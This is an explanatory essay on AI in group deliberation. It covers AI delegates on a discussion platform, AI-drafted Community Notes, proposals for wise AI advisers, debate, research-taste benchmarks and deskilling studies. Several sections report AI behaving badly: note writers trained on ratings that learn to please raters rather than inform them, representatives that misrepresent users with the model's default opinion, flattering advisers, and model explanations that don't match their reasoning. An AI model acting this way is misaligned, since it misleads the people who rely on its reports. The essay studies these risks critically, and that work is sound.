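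The representative then writes an opinion in the user's name. It can read the other opinions and propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing. It also ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Discussions have no rounds or fixed end. When a representative adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their representatives next review it.

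Users don't need to be present for any of this, or even know about it. They can later edit or withdraw an opinion, ask for a new version, or change the memory, the ranking or a proposed statement. The platform then recalculates the result. Each week, it emails each user one of their representative's actions to review, which a language model has picked as the most likely to misrepresent them. Users who want more control can send their representative to a particular discussion, and it will interview them about the topic first.

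By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 representatives. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The judges rated the platform's winning statements as more representative than ones a model wrote in one step in 62% and 93% of clear-cut comparisons. But they relied on the representatives' opinions and user profiles. Nobody asked the users, so the test could not detect a representative that had misunderstood its user.

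### Text written to win approval

An AI that learns from ratings may learn to please raters instead of informing them, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". They still want to train AI writers by predicting how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft and rewarding the AI when the predicted helpfulness score is high. X's AI writer already does something similar. One of its two models was specially trained on what raters found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model and keeps the ones it predicts raters will like best.

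The approval rate can rise while the approved notes become less accurate. Suppose one AI-drafted note in ten contains a serious error, and raters approve 60% of sound notes and 20% of faulty ones. They then approve 56% of all notes, and 3.6% of the approved notes are faulty. If training makes every note more persuasive, raters might approve 80% of sound notes and 60% of faulty ones. The approval rate rises to 78%, but the share of approved notes that are faulty more than doubles, to 7.7%.

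Nobody knows whether this has happened on X, because the studies of AI notes measured ratings and sources, not whether the notes were true. In Li and Bakker's experiment, raters who weren't fully satisfied called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%). The AI notes' better ratings may therefore be due more to sourcing and tone than to accuracy.

Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI criticise a note while another defends it. They haven't tested this on Community Notes, and a similar debate neither helped nor harmed raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. X's AI note writer already uses another safeguard, an AI check that compares screenshots of a post's images or video with the sources the note cites. For example, if a note says a photograph is old, the source has to contain the same photograph. Miller and colleagues evaluated the writer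 by the ratings its notes received, so this check's effect on accuracy is unknown.

Some raters may also try to manipulate the result, a problem that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) studied using simulated raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose ratings best track a note's estimated quality. This made the scores much harder to distort in tests that added simulated attacks to 2024 data. But the method estimates quality from the ratings themselves, so if most raters preferred polished notes to accurate ones, it could give those raters more influence.

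### More drafts than people can rate

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can display it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten. AI writers could make this shortage much worse, so X limits them. A new writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, covering working links, abusive language and predicted helpfulness. Its daily quota then depends mainly on its hit rate:

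hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes with enough ratings to count

A hit rate of 10% allows an AI writer 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 1.4% by this measure, and an AI writer with the same rate would be limited to about five notes a day.

X's own writer is also designed to avoid wasting ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, and others reject weak drafts. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June, the writer used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of displayed notes, nearly four times as many per rating as all other writers combined.

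Miller and colleagues tested the prediction and deletion models on real notes, and both had some success at predicting outcomes. They didn't run a trial with and without the limits, so it isn't clear how much each limit helps. The limits also reward writers for choosing posts where agreement is easy, so an accurate note on a divisive subject may never get written. When a system deletes a note after three ratings, most raters never get to rate it.

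R Street suggests sending raters to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that if 7,040 neglected AI notes got enough ratings, 6,193 more notes would be displayed. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those with a verdict, but they may be worse, because raters can skip notes they don't find helpful. Li and colleagues propose reusing approved notes when the same claim reappears, and grouping near-identical drafts so that people rate only a few. Neither proposal has a published test on Community Notes.

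Asking people to improve drafts takes even more of their attention. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to people's ratings and suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Final versions had higher helpfulness scores than first drafts, so the revisions seem to have helped, but few of the notes reached the public.

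| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 14.1% | 12 |
| Human only | 9.0% | 23 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The posts may have been harder, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note. But each revision also needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. So far, De and colleagues have only proposed carrying some information from old ratings over to the new version and reminding earlier raters to return.

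### Representatives that drift from the people they represent

A representative can save its user's attention only if it says roughly what the user would have said. Low and colleagues looked for signs that representatives were failing to do this by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means almost identical in meaning. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

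The language model may therefore have filled gaps with its own usual answer. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to one may have more distinctive views. Representatives with more information about their users wrote slightly more similar opinions, so longer memories didn't seem to help.

Even fairly accurate representatives can reverse a group's decision if they err in the same direction. Suppose 60 of 100 residents oppose the flood barrier and 40 support it. The representatives report every supporter's view correctly, but for 30% of the opponents they give the model's usual answer, which favours the barrier. They represent 82 residents correctly, yet the count becomes 58 to 42 in favour. If the same 18 errors had been spread proportionally across both sides, the count would still have been about 56 to 44 against.

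Interviewing people about each topic is the only remedy supported by any evidence, but it uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. Low and colleagues also propose dividing the memory into parts, so that users can see which part led to which opinion and correct it. At present, a correction changes what the representative writes in future but not what it has already written elsewhere. A resident whose representative got their views wrong in ten discussions would have to find and fix all ten opinions.

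### Approval without reading

Habermolt lets people correct their representatives, but of the 91 users whose platform-hosted representatives had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. If a council counted their silence as consent, it could claim wide participation even if hardly anyone had read the decision.

The weekly email is meant to prevent this, but the study had no comparison group without it, and people still rarely made revisions. Low and colleagues suggest more frequent reminders, prompts while people are already using the site, and stronger warnings when the risk of misrepresentation is high. These changes might help, although people who ignore the weekly email may also ignore more frequent reminders.

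Zaghouani's design for group statements would trace each phrase to the opinions behind it and include a formal process for objections. Anyone could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times per round, and the system would offer two or three new wordings. People from smaller groups could make more challenges, so that larger groups couldn't dominate. If enough participants objected, for example 20% of those active, the group would have to reconsider the statement. A human facilitator could veto it.

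In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The AI's draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 people objects that the draft leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, then chooses better wording from the alternatives, and the system records the change. But this works only if one of the 12 reads the draft closely enough to notice the omission.

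The last stage of the proposal makes better use of people's limited attention. A random group of participants reviews the statement, the system revises it, and then everyone votes, with a minimum turnout. The town could check its residents' AI representatives in a similar way. If 10% of the representatives' opinions misrepresented their users, asking 50 randomly chosen residents to read theirs carefully would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake. The council could also estimate the error rate from this sample, which it can't do from a few voluntary corrections.

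Zaghouani's design is still untested, but it includes a plan for a trial. About 750 people would take part in five versions of the process, including one without the display of sources and one without challenges. Zaghouani estimates the cost at $11,000 to $15,000. The trial could show whether people use these rights and whether the rights make statements fairer or only more trusted.

### No occasion to change one's mind

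Even a representative that reports its user's views perfectly may deprive the user of a valuable chance to reconsider them. According to Zaghouani, Fishkin's work on deliberative polls found that about 70% of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. A resident who supports the flood barrier might change sides after hearing from somebody whose street it would cut off. If only the resident's representative reads that person's account, it will keep defending the resident's old view.

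People may still learn something from the winning statement. Low and colleagues can't tell how often, because the platform doesn't record why people edit their opinions. They suggest asking users whether the representative got their opinion wrong or they have changed their mind. This would help measure changes of mind but wouldn't encourage people to reconsider their opinions.

Their proposed interviews, which would point out contradictions with a user's earlier views, might do more, though nobody has tested them on the platform. A representative could also show its user the strongest objection it had met and ask for a reply before the final vote. This would use some of the attention that delegation saves, so the town might keep it for decisions as important as the barrier.

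## AI advisers on questions with no answer key

The town has to decide what the barrier is for before it can judge any plan for it. The council might want to protect as much property as it can for the money, or to keep the poorest streets together even if that costs more. An AI system may give excellent advice on this choice, but the town won't be able to tell from later floods whether the advice was good.

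### The 2024 essay competition

Several proposals for such advisers came from an essay competition that the research group AI Impacts held in 2024. Cotton-Barratt, who organised it, reasoned that people make better choices when they understand the issues and have good advice. Advanced AI will put people in high-stakes situations that nobody has much experience with. At some point, the quality of their choices will probably depend on how well AI systems can think about new situations. Cotton-Barratt worried that the systems' wisdom could fall behind their general ability.

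A plan can be clever without being wise if each step follows sensibly from the last but the result defeats the original purpose. The council might decide to build a barrier to save the fishing harbour, narrow the harbour entrance to make the barrier stronger, and then close the entrance to save the cost of a gate. Cotton-Barratt also wanted to prevent philosophical mistakes, such as a wrong view about whether AI systems are conscious. Philosophy here means using thought to try to answer questions whose answers nobody can observe. People and AI systems could make either kind of mistake.

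Some users think AI's wisdom has already fallen behind its intelligence. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is the kind of gap Cotton-Barratt had in mind.

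The competition attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. One of the judges, Andreas Stuhlmüller, looked for essays that improved the relevant concepts, reasoned soundly and had some connection to experiments or working systems. He estimated that the average essay did only one or one and a half of these. Most of the winning proposals are therefore untested ideas.

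### Advisers that imitate people judged wise

The standard way to train an AI adviser would be to have people rate its advice and reward the model for high ratings. Chris Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, thinks this would work badly for wisdom. People disagree about what is wise, and it can take years to find out whether advice was good. People also tend to reveal the answer they hope for when they phrase a question, so the model can learn to give them that answer.

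Leong prefers to train models to imitate particular people. Developers would start with a model trained on internet text, train it further on serious discussions, and then train a separate version on the words of each person they consider wise. If that person is alive, developers can ask them questions for which the model's predictions of their answers are uncertain. They can also ask the person to reconsider answers that seem to conflict. Users would consult several of these imitations and could have them discuss a problem together.

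The main advantage of imitating a particular person is that developers can check the imitation. A living adviser can confirm whether they would recommend giving up the marsh, even though nobody can establish whether doing so would be wise. For a dead author, developers can hold back some writings and test whether the model predicts them. Imitating each person separately also keeps their advice coherent. In Leong's example, Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish.

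However, this check doesn't show whether the person was wise. Suppose the person is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the model gives the same answer as that person 90% of the time, whether or not the person is right. The model is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If the developers had chosen somebody who was right only 40% of the time, the model would be right 42% of the time and would still match that person's answers 90% of the time.

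So the developers still have to decide whom to imitate, and nobody can check whether they chose correctly. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective, but points out that a company that trains a model on ratings also has to choose whose ratings to use, and that this choice is harder for outsiders to see. Leong adds that different groups could choose different people, and that the first advisers could help identify who was missing. The point about ratings is a good one, but the advisers' help is less reassuring, because people chosen for a shared outlook may recommend others who share it.

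### The wisdom explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI system would improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, suggests aiming for a similar process with wisdom. People would build AI advisers, become wiser by using them, and then build better advisers. What improves is the whole group of people and AI systems, perhaps spread across several organisations. The argument has four main premises:

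1. Wiser people find it easier to become wiser still, because they are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.
2. Some group is already wise enough to start the process.
3. The process doesn't need the most powerful AI models, so it could begin before an intelligence explosion.
4. Reckless groups are less likely to start the process or to misuse what it produces.

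Leong supports the third premise by observing that the wisest people we know aren't all exceptionally intelligent. But Leong concedes that OpenAI's o1, an early model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, makes the premise less likely.

For the fourth premise, Leong argues that reckless people care less about wisdom and would make slower progress, since their own judgement is part of the process. If they did succeed, they might recognise their foolishness. But reckless people often think they are wise, and a group sure of its own judgement might pursue the project eagerly and choose advisers who agreed with it.

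The argument depends most on the first premise. Suppose in each round a group builds two new versions of its adviser, one slightly wiser than the current one and one less wise by the same amount, and keeps the version it thinks is wiser. If it chooses correctly with probability q, the average improvement is proportional to 2q − 1. The adviser will gradually improve if the group is right 60% of the time, but get worse if the group is right only 45% of the time.

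Suppose also that people's judgement improves or declines with their adviser's, so that q's distance from 50% grows by a tenth each round. After ten rounds, the group that started at 60% is right 76% of the time, and the one that started at 45% is right 37% of the time. Leong recognises that the process needs a minimum level of wisdom ("garbage in, garbage out"), but thinks that not being too ideological to change course may be enough.

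In this example, a group only has to do better than a coin toss, but flattery can make even fair-minded people do worse. If the wiser version criticises their plans and the other praises them, they may usually choose the flattering version, even if they would have correctly judged the same criticism of somebody else's plans.

Both groups would think they were making progress, because each round gave them an adviser they preferred. To find out whether the adviser was only getting better at pleasing them, they could ask people who had never used it to compare its early and late advice without knowing which was which. If the outsiders preferred the early advice, the group would have good reason to stop. A preference for the late advice would make flattery a less likely explanation, though the outsiders might share some of the group's prejudices.

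In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber has a similar hope for whole societies. If everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser and could trust the reasoning of other people's advisers, the public and governments might agree to avoid an intelligence explosion if it really was dangerous. They would be more willing to act knowing that others had reached the same conclusion. Goldhaber assumes that the advisers would give good answers, but accepts that this may be too hard to confirm and that many developers will have an incentive to call their systems truthful. Most of the difficulty lies in that assumption, since it is much easier to see how people might cooperate once they have trustworthy advisers.

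### Wisdom as stored experience

Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize in the competition, distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot, as the town engineer does by testing a hundred barrier designs on a computer. Amortised optimisation means using the stored results of past experience and computation, as a resident does when saying that nobody should build below the chapel. The rule may have come from generations of floods, and the resident can use it without knowing why it works.

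Laine thinks much of wisdom is stored. Language models are also a product of such storing, because training condenses a vast amount of text into a form they can use quickly. But people can use them to search through alternatives too.

Stored experience is most useful when the world changes slowly. The rule about the chapel will become less reliable if the sea rises higher than it ever has in the town's history. Laine expects AI to speed up change and so make stored experience relatively less important, though not worthless. AI could help with unprecedented problems by simulating what might happen. Laine is less hopeful that it will help people who frame a problem wrongly, as the town would if it treated flooding only as a question of how high to build a wall.

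David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, objects that following stored experience isn't always wise. One arrow-maker may copy an old design after considering that generations of trial and error have probably improved it, while another copies it out of superstition. Their arrows are equally good, but only the first maker is being wise. Some practices also survive because they spread easily rather than because they help anyone. Manley therefore thinks wisdom has more to do with reasoning well about when to rely on experience. This seems right, and it matters for language models because they learn from text that contains popular mistakes as well as tested rules.

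Oscar Delaney's essay *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* also associates wisdom with intuition, but treats this as a reason not to make AI wise. Intuitions are hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith. Delaney thinks people must be able to check the reasons that early advanced AI systems give for their proposals, so developers should build systems that reason carefully rather than ones that offer mysterious wise sayings.

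This is a good argument against accepting unexplained advice, but it doesn't count against Cotton-Barratt's aim, because a system can avoid large errors by reasoning explicitly. Rejecting all unexplained advice would also have a drawback. The town would have lost something valuable if earlier residents had ignored the rule about the chapel because nobody could justify it. A sensible compromise is to treat such advice as a reason to investigate.

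### Keeping the person in charge

*Cyborgism*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, proposes a way to use AI in safety research without handing decisions to systems that pursue goals. It recommends using language models trained only to predict text. These models have no steady aim and will continue a paragraph in almost any direction, so a person has to supply the aim.

The essay's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which shows text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and the user picks one to extend or returns to an earlier branch. Users gradually learn how the model behaves and get better at steering it.

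A user who can discard bad text may benefit from a model whose output varies a lot, because only the best of it matters. If 5% of continuations contain a valuable idea about the marsh, 20 independent continuations have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one that does. But the user still has to recognise the idea, and someone who rejects every continuation that conflicts with their opinion will steer the model back to what they already believed.

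*Cyborgism* acknowledges that much of the evidence for the method is anecdotal. It also warns that developers will be tempted to record users' choices and train a model to make them automatically. That would save people time but remove them from the decisions they were supposed to control.

### Wisdom as managing one's strategies

Johnson and colleagues give a more detailed account of what a wise AI would have to do. They treat wisdom as a set of abilities for handling problems that analysis alone can't solve. Analysis can fall short because the values at stake can't be put on a single scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes, and both problems apply to the barrier.

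People look for possible answers to such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. These include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. The strategies often conflict. For example, the rule "protect the most homes" might favour the barrier, while "avoid losses you can't reverse" might favour the marsh.

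People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage their other strategies. These help them find missing information, choose a strategy that suits the situation, and check whether the result makes sense. The council might ask residents how the marsh has changed, decide that the rule about irreversible losses matters most here, and reconsider if its plan would flood the next village. To do this well, people need to recognise what they don't know, seek out other perspectives and balance competing interests.

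Johnson and colleagues think current AI systems are weakest at this kind of management. Training usually rewards a model for its output, so the model can learn to please a judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest first training a model to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when it should be humble, and then training it to carry that strategy out. Alternatively, developers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only when both are right. A model that correctly guessed how often the marsh floods would get no reward if it should have asked the residents. If training isn't enough, developers may have to change how the models are built.

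Johnson and colleagues would measure the results by adapting tests that psychologists use with people. In these tests, a participant reads about a dilemma and reflects on what to do, and raters score the reflection against fixed criteria. Researchers would write new and more detailed dilemmas for AI, including ones that AI agents might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. But Johnson and colleagues think no test can replace real-world experience, so they want people to introduce such systems slowly.

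These tests would make claims about wise AI much more specific, but a model could learn to write modest, balanced reflections and still act rashly. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations don't always match the reasoning behind their answers. They also leave open whether AI could become wiser than people, and how people would know if it did.

### How well people and AI recognise good judgement

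All these approaches require people to recognise wisdom that they may not have. They may be able to, because people can often recognise a good objection that they would never have thought of. Research proposals offer a way to study how reliably they do this. Researchers have to choose between projects without knowing which will succeed, and they call skill at such choices "research taste".

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgements about AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

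The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. It may have made strong confidence a better guide to what other researchers would think, but the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

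For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew each proposal's score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

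Researchers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each identify it independently with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% is therefore consistent with each being right 87% of the time or only 13% of the time. The lower figure is possible because a whole field can be wrong about which methods are promising.

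The 19 language models that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' preferences between 41% and 60% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. That score alone is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals responded to different questions.

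These figures imply that Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals responded to the same question. Models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

General ability doesn't guarantee a good score on TASTE. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and a third, Astra, scored below it. Astra's result fits Mowshowitz's impression of the model, but a test with 92 pairs can't reliably rank models whose scores are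 so close.

People and models might both do better with more time and information. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals covered similar topics and methods to the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which suggests that the models were generally not finding good ideas that people had missed.

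The experts also found that AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. This combination is dangerous in an adviser because people who can't judge the substance of its advice may judge it by the presentation.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

Debate is a way to help people judge advice they couldn't have produced themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case. This is meant to make a false answer harder to defend, because the opponent can point out where it goes wrong. Suppose one AI tells the council that a new marsh could replace the old one, and the other replies that the county's last replacement marsh attracted half as many birds. The council can look up the bird counts without being expert in ecology.

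Experiments give only limited support for this hope, even on questions with known answers. Seeing arguments on both sides made no clear difference to raters in Google DeepMind's 2025 fact-checking study. Seeing both sides seemed to help the graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but no more than seeing the model's full reasoning. In both experiments people read prepared arguments, so the results don't show how well they would judge a longer debate in which each AI had to answer the other's objections.

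Debate is also less suited to disagreements about values. After the council has checked the bird counts, the two AIs may still disagree about how much birds matter compared with houses, and no record can settle that. The debate would still help by showing the council which part of the disagreement was factual, but the more persuasive AI could win the argument about values whether or not it was right.

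### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

When people can't fully judge an argument, they often consider who made it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses this to argue that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. Schwitzgebel thinks human experts still write better philosophy than language models, so expert authorship is evidence that a paper deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same words.

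Suppose a reader's quick look approves 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. If 30% of experts' papers are good, an expert's paper that passes has a 63% chance of being good. If only 5% of AI papers are good, the chance for an AI paper that passes is 17%. The reader can therefore reasonably treat two equally impressive papers differently depending on who wrote them.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think an expert's approval of an AI's draft is enough. People reading a draft may accept a word that is only roughly right, when writing for themselves would have made them search for the right one. They may also not know everything that would have influenced their own choice of words.

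Philosophers who commented on the article raised several objections. Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal is already strong evidence of quality, so it may no longer matter much who wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that published papers vary greatly and that the author has usually thought hardest about the subject. Eli Alshanetsky accepted that human wording is valuable but doubted that journals could enforce a ban, since they have no public way to verify who wrote a text. Editors would have to rely on authors' honesty or their own suspicions.

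Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be worth reading. It would, but mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so they have less need to know where it came from. Philosophical arguments usually depend on premises that nobody can check in this way.

Schwitzgebel's argument is reasonable as long as human experts produce a larger share of good work than language models do. If the models became better at philosophy, the argument would no longer hold and could even favour AI, but readers might be slow to notice the change. One commenter said they found passages by Claude hard to follow and could not tell whether they made sense at all. They would have assumed that a human author's writing was worth the effort. An AI wiser than its readers would face this problem whenever its best advice was hard to understand.

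### Helping people think without a wise AI

After the competition, Manley was more optimistic about AI that improves people's thinking than about AI that reaches wise conclusions for them. The first kind doesn't have to be wise itself. Richard Yetter Chappell's entry proposes a map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered. Maximilian Noichl built a prototype of a similar tool for the philosophy of AI. The council could use a map like this to find arguments about duties to future people, then judge them for itself.

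Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley propose AI advisers for government that would also answer questions officials should have asked but didn't. Such an adviser would have more influence, because it would help decide what the council thought about. But it is often easier to see that a question matters than to answer it. Councillors who had considered only the barrier's height could immediately see why they should also ask where the rainwater would go.

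People can also test some of the skills that wisdom requires. Gabriel Recchia's entry recommends building collections of examples to train and test AI systems on finding errors, noticing when small mistakes add up, and identifying misleading statements. The town could take old plans, insert mistakes and measure how many an adviser found. One could be a plan to save the harbour that ends by closing its entrance. An adviser that found this mistake might still be wrong about how much the marsh matters, but the council would have some evidence that the adviser could notice when a plan would defeat its own purpose.

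## Dependence and the loss of human skill

Before the town bought its AI system, the engineer studied tide tables and drains ahead of every storm. Now that the AI predicts which streets will flood, the engineer has less reason to do this and gets less practice. This can weaken the engineer's judgement, leaving the engineer with less to add to the AI's predictions and less able to catch its mistakes.

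When two engineers are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the hybrid confirmation tree is right 82.6% of the time. If lack of practice reduces both engineers to 60%, the tree is right only 74.4% of the time, and the town would do better with the AI alone. The town would then have a reason to consult the engineers even less, which would weaken their skills further.

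A trial in Turkish schools suggests that people with weaker judgement also get less from AI help. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes how researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant. The teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Students' average achievement didn't change, but students did worse on external exams if their teachers' classes had already had low marks. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that strong teachers revise the AI's drafts while weak ones use them as they are. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't observe lessons.

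People can become dependent on AI by losing a skill, by never acquiring it, or by failing to notice that they lack it. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them without AI before and after a period of using it. To show that AI kept people from learning a skill, researchers need to compare learners who had AI with learners who didn't, on a test taken without it. They can show that people misjudge their own performance by comparing people's estimates with their scores.

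### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it.

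The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). They had an average of 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so their skill was unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons.

However, the two periods differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences between the patients probably remain. The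 study also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, and busier doctors may have spent less time.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of them, no better than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Yet across 44 trials that Zhou cites, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If it also helped in Poland, something else must have reduced detection in the second period. The patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have become less watchful. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, though their data can't settle the question. They suggest that earlier trials may even have exaggerated AI's benefit, by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whose performance had already declined from using AI.

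A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
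|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. But they had gained more than a year of experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results don't rule out a loss either, since the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%. The AI never improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

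Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect the AI's help on most days may look less carefully when it is off, then recover once they know it has gone. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, though a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

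### Whether students still learn

The evidence is stronger for skills that people never acquire, because researchers can randomly assign students to use AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises a trial with 994 school students in which an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%. But when the students later took a test without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning improved practice performance by 127% and removed much of the later harm. How well students do with AI can therefore be a poor guide to what they have learned.

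Two trials published in 2026 reached opposite results. In Sierra Leone, Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in 48 mathematics classes for eight weeks. The University of Maryland randomly chose some of 30 instructors to receive an AI study assistant for their courses. The table combines details from the university's account, Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), and a Romanian news report, Playtech's *AI la facultate*.

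| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 1,763 | 2,379 |
| How they used the AI | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned and led | On their own, if they chose to |
| How much they used it | 69% for at least 12 hours | 15% at least once |
| What they used it for | 5% of conversations mainly sought direct answers | 74% of requests sought answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% sought feedback |
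| Result | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher | Final grades 4.1 points lower out of 100 |

In Sierra Leone, 76% of the AI's messages asked guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. The gain was enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. But students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

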